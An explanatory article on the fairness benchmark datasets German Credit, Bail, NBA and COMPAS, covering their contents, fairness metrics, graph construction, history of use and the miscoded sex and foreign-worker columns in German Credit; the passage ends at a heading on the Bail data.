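# German Credit, Bail and NBA as fairness benchmarks: what the datasets contain and what they can show

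## What is in these datasets, and how is fairness measured on them?

A fairness benchmark is a dataset on which researchers test whether a prediction method treats groups of people alike. Each record describes one person and contains features, a label and a sensitive attribute. The features are the model's inputs, such as the size of a loan or the number of earlier arrests. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or nationality, defines the groups that researchers compare. Researchers train a model on some of the records, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and report how often the predictions are correct and how much they differ between groups. A new method counts as progress if it narrows the gap between groups without losing much accuracy.

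Much of this testing uses a handful of datasets. Work on tables of records usually uses German Credit, which covers clients of a German bank, and COMPAS, which covers people arrested in one Florida county. Work on graphs also uses German Credit, along with Bail, which covers American defendants, and NBA, a small dataset of basketball players. These datasets are still in use. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026), for example, tests its method on German Credit and on Bail, which it lists under its other name, Recidivism.

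### The people, the labels and the links

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In these datasets every node is a person, but the meaning of an edge varies. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, built the NBA graph from a table of players' statistics for the 2016–17 season and joined players who were connected on Twitter, so its edges record real connections between people. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, had no such connections for German or Bail, so they joined people with similar records. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, call the resulting graphs semi-synthetic because researchers computed the edges between real records.

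| | German | Bail (Recidivism) | NBA | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 bank clients | 18,876 defendants released on bail | 403 players | 7,214 people arrested |
| Features | 27 (20 in the original table) | 18 | 39 | 53 columns in the file, including the COMPAS scores |
| Label | good or bad credit risk | "bail" or "no bail" | salary above the median or not | charged with a new crime within two years or not |
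| Sensitive attribute | gender | race (Black or White) | nationality (US or overseas) | race |
| Edges | computed (21,742) | computed (311,870) | real Twitter links (10,621) | none |

The edge counts come from Qian and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues give higher counts, 22,242 for German and 321,308 for Bail. In both cases the excess is exactly half the number of people, which suggests that they counted a link from each person to themselves. For NBA, Dai and Wang report 16,570, perhaps because they counted a link twice when two players follow each other.

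In German Credit, a "good" client is one who complied with the credit contract, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The original table, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* in the same repository, has 20 features. In Bail, Agarwal and colleagues use "bail" to mean that a person is unlikely to commit a violent crime if released. Everyone in the data had already been released on bail, so the label does not record a judge's decision to release someone.

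Bail and COMPAS are separate datasets, though both concern American defendants and reoffending. The Bail records come from several state courts and cover 1990 to 2009. COMPAS is a commercial risk-scoring tool, and the news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset of the same name to test it for bias, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. ProPublica obtained the tool's scores for about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. The online case study *Predicting Crime* counts 7,214 rows in the resulting file, one per defendant.

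The name "Credit" is also easy to misread, because in graph papers it often means a third graph by Agarwal and colleagues, with 30,000 credit card holders, rather than German Credit.

### Counting the gap

Two measures of group difference appear in nearly all of this work. Write y for the label, ŷ for the model's prediction and s for the sensitive attribute, each coded as 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

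ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

The probabilities are simply shares of people in the test records, and papers usually give the gaps in percentage points. Zero means no gap.

Suppose a bank has 20 past borrowers, ten men and ten women, and the positive label means that the person repaid. Five men and four women repaid. A model predicts repayment for six men, four of whom repaid, and for three women, all of whom repaid. The rate of positive predictions is 60% for men and 30% for women, so ΔSP is 30 points. Among those who repaid, the model predicts repayment for 80% of the men (four of five) and 75% of the women (three of four), so ΔEO is 5 points. Its predictions are correct for 16 of the 20 people.

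If the model's one mistake about a woman is corrected, accuracy rises to 17 of 20 and ΔSP falls to 20 points, but ΔEO rises from 5 to 20 points, because the model now predicts repayment for every woman who repaid but still not for one man who did. The correction helps women, who receive fewer positive predictions than men, but makes one of the two fairness scores worse.

ΔEO also depends on which outcome researchers code as positive. If default is coded as positive in the original predictions, ΔSP stays at 30 points, but ΔEO rises from 5 to 40 because the model flagged all six women who defaulted and only three of the five men who did. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, note that researchers usually code the advantageous outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, as positive. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion, avoids the choice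 by requiring equal rates across groups for each label.

Even a perfectly accurate model has a nonzero ΔSP when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label, which is 50% for the men in the example and 40% for the women. A model that predicted all 20 outcomes correctly would therefore have a ΔEO of zero but a ΔSP of 10 points. In German Credit, Qian and colleagues count 499 of the 690 men and 201 of the 310 women as having the good label. Those base rates are 72.3% and 64.8%, so a perfect predictor would have a ΔSP of about 7.5 points over the whole dataset. The same calculation for Bail also gives 7.5 points. A model can only get well below that figure by misclassifying some people. Its designers may want that if they think the labels are unjust, but they can't use ΔSP to judge whether the labels are unjust.

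At the other extreme, a model that gives everybody the same prediction has no gap on either measure. In one NBA run by Qian and colleagues, the selected model had a ΔSP and a ΔEO of exactly zero, with an accuracy of 47.89% and an F1 score of zero, which is the pattern of a model that classed no player as highly paid. Papers report accuracy and F1 next to the gaps so that readers can spot such cases. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Papers also commonly report AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends on the ranking and not on the threshold for a positive prediction, so it can be high even when a model gives everybody the same prediction. In this run it was 79.80%, the highest of the four runs in that comparison.

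None of these measures accounts for how serious a mistake is. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the original German Credit table specifies that classing a bad customer as good should count as five times worse than classing a good customer as bad. The graph papers mostly report accuracy, AUC and F1 instead.

### Why a graph might widen the gap

The simplest model in these comparisons is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that passes one person's features through a few layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to make a prediction. It does not use the graph's edges. A graph neural network (GNN) mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours before it predicts. Most papers use the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard simple GNN, as a baseline.

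The mixing is close to plain averaging. In the form that Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, analyse, a person i with dᵢ neighbours gets the new value

ĥᵢ = (1 / (dᵢ + 1)) × (hᵢ + the sum of hⱼ over all neighbours j)

where h stands for a person's current list of numbers, at first just the features. The network multiplies this average by weights that it learned in training and applies a non-linear function, and that completes one layer. (A common variant gives less weight to neighbours who have many links.) A second layer averages the results of the first, so that a person's prediction comes to depend on neighbours of neighbours as well.

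Dai and Wang describe the concern that started this line of research. People tend to link to people like themselves. When most of a person's neighbours belong to their own group, averaging over neighbours makes members of each group look more alike and the two groups more distinct, so the predictions begin to correlate with group membership.

Averaging scores over a graph can change ΔSP, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose two members of group A have scores of 4 and 8, two members of group B have scores of 2 and 6, and a model accepts anyone with a score of at least 5. Without a graph, the model accepts one person from each group, so ΔSP is zero. If the graph connects the two members of each group and their scores are averaged, both members of A have a score of 6 and both members of B have a score of 4. The model then accepts all of A and none of B, so ΔSP rises to 100 points,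 although the group means have not changed. If the graph instead connects people across groups, pairing 4 with 6 and 8 with 2, everyone has a score of 5 and ΔSP is zero again.

So averaging pulls in two directions. It can bring the group means together, which hides group membership, and it shrinks the spread within each group, which exposes it. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, worked out when the second effect wins. In their analysis, bias (roughly, how much the averaged features reveal about the sensitive attribute) grows if

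(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

Here ν₁ − ν₂ is the fraction of the original distance between the group means that remains after averaging, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the numbers of people, including themselves, that members of each group average over. With links inside the groups, the four-person example gives 1² × 2 = 2, and the bias grows. With links across the groups, none of the distance remains, and the result is 0. The proof assumes randomly generated graphs and normally distributed features, so it is only a guide for real data. It does show that a tendency to link within groups increases bias only if it is strong enough, contrary to the common belief that any such tendency does. The condition is easier to meet in dense graphs, where each person averages over many others.

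In the NBA graph, Jiang and colleagues found that 72% of edges join players of the same nationality group. Random linking would already produce about 61%, because the larger group is 2.77 times the size of the smaller one. In two graphs from the Slovak social network Pokec, where the sensitive attribute is the user's region, 95% of edges join users of the same group. The position of these edges also matters. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats a same-group edge as risky mainly where it touches a node with many links or lies in a tightly knit cluster, because repeated averaging then carries the group signal further.

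Lin and colleagues tested for this effect directly on one of the Pokec graphs. They trained an MLP and a GCN of the same size on the same features, leaving out the sensitive attribute, region. They then tried to recover each person's region from the output of each network's first layer. They could do no better with the MLP's output than by guessing the majority region for everybody. With the GCN's output, they could often identify members of the minority region too, provided that those people's neighbours came from the same region, because the averaging had restored information about the withheld attribute.

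Kariotakis and Konar prove an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. It depends on the same two quantities, the distance between the group means and the spread within each group. A smaller spread lowers this limit. This doesn't quite contradict the four-person example, because their method first makes the group means equal, so there is no gap between them that a smaller spread could make easier to detect.

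The first measurements on the NBA graph seemed to confirm the worry. Dai and Wang reported that ΔSP rose from 6.0 points with an MLP to 7.9 with a GCN, and ΔEO from 6.1 to 17.8, while accuracy improved from 63.6% to 71.2%. The rise in ΔEO is large, but the rise in ΔSP is hardly bigger than the variation between their runs. When Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison three years later, ΔSP fell from 4.0 points with the MLP to 2.0 with the GCN. ΔEO still rose, but only from 0.8 to 3.3.

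## How did they become standard fairness tests?

German Credit was the first of these datasets to become a fairness test. It was added to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1994, and Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) used it in *Discrimination-aware data mining* to assess a method for finding discriminatory rules in data. A rule here is a pattern of the form "people with these features get this outcome". They showed that deleting the sensitive attributes does not rule out discrimination, because a person with background knowledge can work out which groups a neutral-looking rule affects.

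Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people from particular neighbourhoods, illustrates the problem. Suppose a bank refuses 90% of applicants from one district, and a census shows that 80% of those applicants belong to a minority. At least 70% of the applicants must then be minority members who are refused. The bank's rule mentions only the district, but it implies that the bank refuses at least 87.5% of the district's minority applicants (70 out of every 80).

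The same three researchers kept using the dataset. They validated a set of statistical measures of discrimination on it in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), and in *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010) they added a second financial dataset, from a 1999 data-mining contest. German Credit was an awkward choice for studying unfair decisions because its label records whether clients complied with their contracts, not what the bank decided. Other researchers adopted it anyway. *Lecture 4* from MPI-SWS, a German research institute, describes it as "a small dataset used in many papers about discrimination" and compares it to Zachary's karate club, a network of 34 people that network scientists use as a standard example.

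ProPublica released the COMPAS data in 2016 with an investigation reporting that the risk tool was biased against Black defendants. Researchers could now download a current, publicly debated example of the problem they were studying, involving named courts and companies. *Tackling Documentation Debt*, by Fabris, Messina and colleagues, credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but doubts that it makes a good general-purpose benchmark.

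### How many papers use them?

The best counts come from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the longer version of that survey. It covers the proceedings of seven major conferences on machine learning, data mining, computer vision and the ethics of AI, and of more than twenty specialist workshops, from 2014 to June 2021. It selected articles whose titles contained word fragments such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat", "equal" or "parit". Two authors read the results and removed articles that used these words in another sense, which left 558. The survey counted a dataset if an article used it to train or test an algorithm, or examined the data in depth.

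They found 226 datasets. More than 100 were used in only one article each, partly because some of them are not public, and only nine were used in ten or more. Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, was the most common, with 118 articles. COMPAS was used in 81 and German Credit in 35. These counts are 21%, 15% and 6% of all the articles, including any that used no data. The COMPAS articles must all have appeared in the five years after ProPublica released the file, whereas German Credit was available for the whole period.

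The shares are much higher among papers that propose or test fair classifiers for tabular data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, started from the same collection of articles and kept 142 of this kind. COMPAS appeared in 69 of them, nearly half, and German Credit in 22. They also checked a set of papers from 2023 for changes since 2021 and found much the same practices, except that researchers had quickly taken up Folktables, a newer family of census datasets.

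In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), Le Quy, Roy and colleagues describe the popular datasets rather than count papers. They searched Google Scholar for public tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, favouring well-cited papers and established venues. For each dataset, they mapped the statistical links between the sensitive attributes, the other features and the label, then measured the accuracy and fairness of a classifier trained on it. Their overview has 15 entries, but two are versions of COMPAS and two come from the same Portuguese school records.

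Bail is not among the 15, or among the nine most used datasets in the larger survey. It seems to be popular almost entirely because of the graph that Agarwal and colleagues made from it.

### Why researchers return to the same data

A fairness test needs a public file in which each record has a sensitive attribute and an outcome that matters to the person. Of the 15 entries in the overview by Le Quy and colleagues, only German Credit and a table of Taiwanese credit card clients record whether individuals met their debts, and only the two COMPAS entries record whether individuals reoffended. A researcher who wanted to illustrate a paper with lending or criminal justice, two of the standard examples of high-stakes prediction, therefore had two or three files to choose from.

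Privacy is one reason for the shortage. Simson and colleagues point out that European data protection law restricts the use of information about religion and health, and that organisations have other incentives not to collect sensitive attributes. None of the 36 tabular datasets in their study recorded religion or beliefs. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no paper in the study used those columns as a sensitive attribute. The remaining sensitive attributes are mostly sex, race and age, so the methods are tested on those.

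Fabris and colleagues see the main merit of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the combination of data from real human processes and protected attributes. The files are also free and small. German Credit covers a thousand bank clients, and a simple model trains on them in seconds, so a researcher can repeat an experiment many times with different settings.

Once a few papers have reported results on a dataset, researchers have another reason to use it. A new method has to beat older ones, and this is easiest to show on data for which the older methods' results are already published. Researchers who switch to a new dataset have to rerun every competing method on it, which is difficult without the original code. Simson and colleagues found code for only 108 of the 280 experiments they examined.

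This last reason is weaker than it looks, because two papers can name the same dataset and use different data. Among 59 COMPAS papers that gave enough detail, the same study found eight ways of handling the race column. The most common was to discard everyone who was neither Black nor White. The researchers tested the effect of such choices on Bank Marketing, a dataset about telephone sales at a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them, first by F1 and then by equalized odds gap. The F1 rankings largely agreed across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean an identical order). For the fairness rankings the average was 0.04, so the ranking on one version was almost no help in predicting the ranking on another. A fairness result copied from an older paper is therefore a sound comparison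 only if both papers prepared the data in the same way.

### Two papers supplied the graphs

Researchers who study fairness on graphs need the same data as other fairness researchers, plus a network connecting the people in it. Few organisations publish such data, and social networks are a poor substitute because users often hide the relevant details. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users make their complete profiles public. They also note that earlier work on fair graph learning used networks with no features attached to the people.

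So they assembled their own data. The NBA graph began as a table on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. The two Pokec graphs, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, are much larger, and their label is the user's field of work. These graphs had real links, but the stakes were rather low. Agarwal and colleagues wanted data on critical decisions in criminal justice and lending, and a few months later they presented German, Bail and the larger Credit graph as "three new graph datasets", which had higher stakes but lacked real links.

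The second paper also tested the first paper's method, FairGNN, on the new graphs, but it did not test its own method, NIFTY, on NBA or Pokec. Later researchers had two separate sets of three graphs, each with its own published results. Jiang and colleagues used NBA and the two Pokec samples in 2022, as did *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes* (2023), which introduced a method called FairAC and compared it with FairGNN. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead took German, Bail and Credit, and described them as widely used. Researchers then began to combine the two sets. In *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024), another team repeated the FairAC experiments and added Credit and Bail to the original three graphs. In 2024, Qian and colleagues listed six graphs as commonly used in the field, the same six that appeared in the two 2021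 papers.

An early review is more optimistic. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022) calls the growth of graph fairness datasets "impressively fast" compared with that of tabular datasets, and lists networks from several domains. But some of these, such as a network of interacting proteins and collaborations between physicists, can be used to test whether an algorithm treats groups of nodes evenly but contain no decision like a loan or bail. To study such decisions, researchers still had to rely on tables converted into graphs, and the review mentions German, Bail and Credit as examples.

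The graphs also vary between papers. The Credit graph always has 30,000 people, but Qian and colleagues count 1,421,858 edges, the FairAC reproduction gives 200,526, and Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, give 137,377. Different ways of counting edges could explain a factor of two, but hardly a factor of ten, so some of these papers probably describe different graphs under one name. Descriptions of the labels have drifted as well. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* calls the Bail label "bail decision", although the label concerns defendants' conduct after release.

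### Use in 2025 and 2026

Fabris and colleagues counted how many papers use each dataset in the wider fairness field, but nobody appears to have done the same for graph fairness. Recent papers show that the 2021 graphs are still in regular use, including with types of model that the original work did not use. Luo and colleagues list NBA, German and Bail among the datasets for fairness research on graph transformers, which let each node use information from distant nodes as well as its neighbours. They also list German and Bail for graph condensation, which replaces a large graph with a small artificial one that takes less computation to train on.

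*Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used all three datasets to test a technique that replaces the usual training of a neural network with simple operations on very long vectors. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used NBA and German Credit to study models that generate new graphs. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, June 2026) described NBA, Pokec and German Credit as standard in the field, but built its own graph for German Credit by linking each client to the most similar others. Its results on German Credit are therefore not directly comparable with those on the 2021 graph.

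Researchers often know about the criticisms and use the data anyway. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a plan for a research project, proposes using German and Credit because they are common in fairness research. It also acknowledges the objection that edges computed from the features may add no information. The project would supplement the two graphs with synthetic data and with anonymised records from an industrial partner, a source most researchers do not have.

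Researchers still use these datasets partly because they are easy to get. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (August 2026), a reproducibility study, uses German, NBA, Credit, Pokec and a Facebook graph, all downloaded from PyGDebias, a public collection of graph fairness datasets and code. The study tests link prediction, in which a model guesses which pairs of people are connected. The connections in NBA are between players on Twitter, while those in German Credit were created by an earlier researcher's rule for joining similar people.

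## Can German Credit show unequal treatment of women?

Researchers cannot use German Credit to measure a gender gap because the data does not identify which people are women. One of its codes covers both women who are married, separated or divorced and men who are single. The original documentation did not show this, and papers still compare 690 "men" with 310 "women", although about two thirds of the people counted as women were men.

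### Loans from the 1970s

The records describe 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Walter Häußler first used them in the late 1970s, in a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Fabris and colleagues infer from Häußler's affiliation that the bank was most likely Hypo Bank. The data later reached Hans Hofmann, a professor at the University of Hamburg, who presumably passed them to Statlog, a European project that compared classification methods. A representative of the University of Strathclyde then donated them to the UCI repository. The repository names Hofmann as the source, and some papers, such as *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), credit a Hamburg academic with compiling the data.

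The bank had judged all of these clients creditworthy, so the file contains no refusals and cannot show whether the bank turned women away more often than men. Clients who paid every instalment on time are labelled good, and those with any problem from a late payment to a default are labelled bad.

The file has 700 good and 300 bad loans, a much higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, because bad loans were oversampled to balance the two classes. This also enlarges differences between groups. Under the usual split, 27.7% of the "men" and 35.2% of the "women" have bad loans, a gap of 7.5 points. If only 5% of the bank's loans actually went bad, reweighting the records to match would lower these shares to 4.5% and 6.2%, a gap of less than 2 points. A gap in percentage points on this file is therefore not an estimate of the gap among the bank's clients.

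Even the loan amounts are transformed values that keep the order of the originals. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, neither the formula nor the original amounts are known.

### Accepting a bad client costs five times as much

The original documentation, reproduced in WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset*, requires researchers to use a cost matrix, a table of penalties for wrong predictions. The penalty is 5 for accepting a bad client, 1 for refusing a good one, and 0 for a correct decision. If p is the probability that a client is good, the average penalty is 5 × (1 − p) for accepting and p for refusing. A lender should therefore accept only clients for whom p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

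Here is how three simple rules do on all 1,000 clients:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 70.0% | 1,500 |
| Refuse everyone | 30.0% | 700 |
| Accept only clients with at least 200 marks in a checking account, or a salary account there for at least a year | 60.2% | 582 |

The figures for the last rule are calculated from a German code table in the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, which gives each category's share of the good loans and of the bad loans. Accepting everyone is the most accurate of the three rules but also the most expensive.

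Fairness papers commonly report accuracy anyway. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives 73.7% for logistic regression and 69.4% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The XGBoost figure is slightly worse than accepting everyone. Most graph papers leave out the costs too. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) trains its model with standard cross-entropy loss, which penalises both kinds of mistake equally. The costs could still be taken into account later, when someone turns the model's probabilities into decisions.

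The choice also affects the fairness scores. A model that accepts anyone with a better than even chance of repaying uses a threshold of 50%, while the cost matrix implies a threshold of 83%. Different people fall near each threshold, so a gap between groups that is small at one may be larger at the other.

### Which codes were wrong?

For 25 years, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation for German Credit gave the wrong meanings for many codes. Ulrike Grömping worked out the correct meanings and published them in 2019 in *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*. UCI added a corrected file the same year, whose description notes "severe errors" in the old coding information.

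Eight variables had mislabeled categories. Each row below lists the labels in the order of the old codes, so the first label in the middle column and the first in the right-hand column refer to the same people.

| Variable | Old meanings | Corrected meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | below 0 marks; 0 to 200; 200 or more; no account | no account; below 0 marks; 0 to 200; 200 or more |
| Credit history | no loans or all repaid; all loans at this bank repaid; current loans on schedule; past delays; critical account or loans elsewhere | past delays; critical account or loans elsewhere; no loans or all repaid; current loans on schedule; all loans at this bank repaid |
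| Purpose | new car; used car; furniture; radio or television; appliances; repairs; education; holiday; retraining; business; other | other; new car; used car; furniture; radio or television; appliances; repairs; education; holiday; retraining; business |
| Savings | below 100 marks; 100 to 500; 500 to 1,000; 1,000 or more; unknown or none | unknown or none; below 100 marks; 100 to 500; 500 to 1,000; 1,000 or more |
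| Personal status and sex | divorced or separated man; divorced, separated or married woman; single man; married or widowed man; single woman (a code that nobody has) | divorced or separated man; single man, or divorced, separated or married woman; married or widowed man; single woman |
| Property | real estate; building society savings or life insurance; car or other; unknown or none | unknown or none; car or other; building society savings or life insurance; real estate |
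| Housing | rented; owned; free | free; rented; owned |
| Foreign worker | yes; no | no; yes |

In the rows for checking account, purpose, savings and housing, the last category belongs at the front. The old documentation contained a clue to this, because no borrower in the data had the code for a holiday loan and the code was marked "does not exist?". In the corrected order, the empty category is education, and nine people borrowed for a holiday.

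Another four columns look like ordinary numbers but contain codes for ranges. Under "instalment rate", a 4 means that the instalments take less than 20% of a client's disposable income and a 1 means that they take 35% or more, so a higher number stands for a lighter burden. The other three columns are years at the current address, number of loans at the bank and number of dependants.

The errors in the old documentation made some patterns look absurd. It listed 293 clients as having a "critical account" or loans elsewhere, yet 83% of them were good credit risks. These clients had repaid all their earlier loans at the bank. The 40 clients it listed as having a spotless history had paid late before, and only 15 of them were good risks. But not every correction makes the data more intuitive. With the right codes, 79% of clients with no known property were good risks, against 56% of those who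 owned real estate.

Fabris and colleagues point out that a model's predictions do not depend on what the codes mean, because the algorithm receives the same input either way. But the meanings matter to anyone who explains a prediction or chooses a sensitive attribute.

### Who are the 310 "women"?

The usual way to obtain a gender column is to take everyone whose old code describes a woman and call the rest men. Only one of the codes in use had such a description. The German code table from the University of Hamburg shows who these people were. Its percentages convert into the following counts:

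| Old meaning | Corrected meaning | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Divorced, separated or married women | Divorced, separated or married women | 72 | 34 | 106 |
| Divorced, separated or married women | Single men | 129 | 75 | 204 |
| Single men | Married or widowed men | 402 | 146 | 548 |
| Married or widowed men | Single women | 67 | 25 | 92 |

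The 310 people labeled as women are thus 106 women and 204 single men. The 690 labeled as men are 598 men and 92 single women, who make up almost half of all the women in the data.

With the usual split, 64.8% of the "women" and 72.3% of the "men" are good clients. With the corrected counts, 70.2% of women (139 of 198) and 70.0% of men (561 of 802) are good clients, so the gap nearly disappears. The apparent difference between the sexes was largely a difference between single men, 63% of whom were good clients, and married or widowed men, 73% of whom were.

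The corrected totals cannot be used to repair the gender column. The table gives the number of women among the 310, but all 310 have the same code in the file, so the women cannot be identified. Leaving out the 310 does not solve the problem either. The sex of the remaining 598 men and 92 women is known, but all of the women are single and none of the men are, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of sex from that of marital status. A further difficulty is that the code table does not mention widows in any category, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

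According to the University of Hamburg document, the codes are points based on the judgement of experienced loan officers. Single men and non-single women share a code because the officers gave both groups 2 points. Single women got 4, married or widowed men 3, and divorced or separated men 1. More points seem to mean a better credit risk, because the highest scores in other columns go to clients with large savings or real estate. If the bank used these scores to decide on loans, it treated people differently by sex and marital status, and single women did best, but the points alone do not show how it used them.

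### What happens to the reported gender gaps?

*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, which appeared before the correction, reports that women were 27% more likely than men to have a bad rating. That figure is exactly the ratio of 35.2% to 27.7%, so it compares the mixed group of 310 with everyone else. On the corrected counts, women were about 1% less likely than men to have a bad rating.

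Researchers continued to use the column to identify sex after the correction was available. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) tests for gender discrimination using 310 applicants labelled as women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 labelled as men, of whom 191 defaulted. It finds several of its scoring models unfair, but these are the same two mixed groups, so the result does not show that the models disadvantage women. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that use sex as a protected attribute on this dataset. They advise fairness researchers not to use the column at all, and call experiments that use it "noisy at best".

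The German graph has the same fault, since Qian and colleagues' counts of men and women match the usual split exactly. A method that narrows the "gender" gap on this graph narrows the gap between the mixed group of 310 people and the other 690. If it does so by accepting more of the 310, about two in three of the people who can benefit are men. If it accepts fewer of the 690, all 92 single women are among those who can lose.

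The column can serve as a technical test, because the two groups have different base rates and one can check whether an algorithm equalises their acceptance rates. The old experiments therefore have some value as comparisons between algorithms. But the groups should then have neutral names, and the results are not evidence about how women are treated.

Fabris and colleagues think the dataset's main advantage is that it comes from credit scoring at an actual bank, which makes the task more realistic than predicting incomes from census records. But the loans are half a century old, and they think this severely limits any lessons for society today.

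### Are foreign workers or age a better choice?

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which describe the data in nearly identical terms, treat three columns as protected attributes: sex, age and whether the client was a foreign worker. The German term for a foreign worker is *Gastarbeiter*, or guest worker, the name for people West Germany recruited from abroad.

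The old coding marks 963 of the 1,000 clients as foreign workers, a suspiciously high number for a regional bank in Germany. The real number is 37. The mistake also reverses the gap between the groups. Under the old codes, 69% of foreign workers and 89% of other clients were good. In fact, 89% of foreign workers (33 of 37) and 69% of other clients were good, perhaps because the bank lent only to the safest foreign workers. Only four foreign workers had bad loans, so a handful of people could change the 89% figure considerably, and a test set would contain even fewer bad loans from this group.

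Age is more reliable, because the file gives it in years and Grömping's correction did not change it. The difference between age groups is also larger. Of the 190 clients aged 25 or under, 110 (58%) were good credit risks, compared with 590 of the 810 older clients (73%).

Almost all of this difference is between the youngest clients and the rest. In the German table, the share of good clients is between 72% and 75% in every age band from 26 onwards. The size of an age gap therefore depends on where researchers divide the clients. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* divides them at 25, while the two papers that also use foreign worker status put everyone under 30 in one group, which mixes the riskiest clients with those aged 26 to 29, who repaid about as often as older clients.

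Le Quy and colleagues found a direct statistical link between age and the faulty gender column in German Credit, and asked whether a model that is fair with respect to one would be fair with respect to the other. The link may well come from the coding, since most of the people coded as women are single men, and single people tend to be young.

Age is the most reliable of the three attributes for comparing algorithms, but results for age cannot show how an algorithm treats women. People also disagree more about whether lenders may consider age, because young people have had less time to show that they repay their debts. The file leaves out refused applicants and contains too many bad loans, which limits results for age as well as for sex.

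### Do researchers now use the corrected file?

Both versions are available. In August 2026, the original dataset's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository still showed the old meanings, although the corrected file has its own page. OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets, distributes the old version as Hofmann (1994), *German Credit dataset*.

R packages differ in whether their data include Grömping's corrections. The data in rchallenge do, according to R Documentation's *German Credit Data*. So do the data in liver, whose April 2026 entry, R Documentation's *South German Credit Data*, describes the problematic column only as combined information on personal status and sex. The package klaR still has the uncorrected data, as RDocumentation's *GermanCredit* shows. In gamclass, R Documentation's *german* cites Grömping's report but keeps the old codes. The package most relevant to this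 research is fairml, which was written for fair machine learning. Its version, in R Documentation's *German Credit Data*, has a ready-made gender column derived from the old variable.

The mistake survives partly because some prepared versions of the dataset already have a separate gender column, so researchers who start from them never see the combined variable. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* uses one such version from Kaggle, with 690 men and 310 women, and describes the women as disadvantaged. Other researchers still split the variable themselves. *First-See-Then-Design*, from April 2026, describes sorting the original categories into male and female, and cites earlier work as its model.

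Some researchers noticed the problem, including Szepannek and Lübke (2021), who used the corrected data in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*. But researchers who know that the dataset has been criticised do not always know about the problems with its codes. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) cite the survey by Fabris and colleagues and acknowledge two of its objections, the age of the data and the surplus of bad loans, but they chose German Credit partly for its "clear encoding". They used it to generate 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions of loan applicants, in which a wrong code would produce a false statement.

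Other recent papers treat the dataset as reliable. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) says that German Credit has become popular as a "reliable benchmark" for methods that reduce bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with nine attributes, including sex, to check programs written by AI. It justifies choosing sex as the protected attribute by citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's equal treatment act. The legal reasoning is sound, but German Credit has no column that reliably records a client's sex.

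## Where did the Bail data come from, and what does it record?

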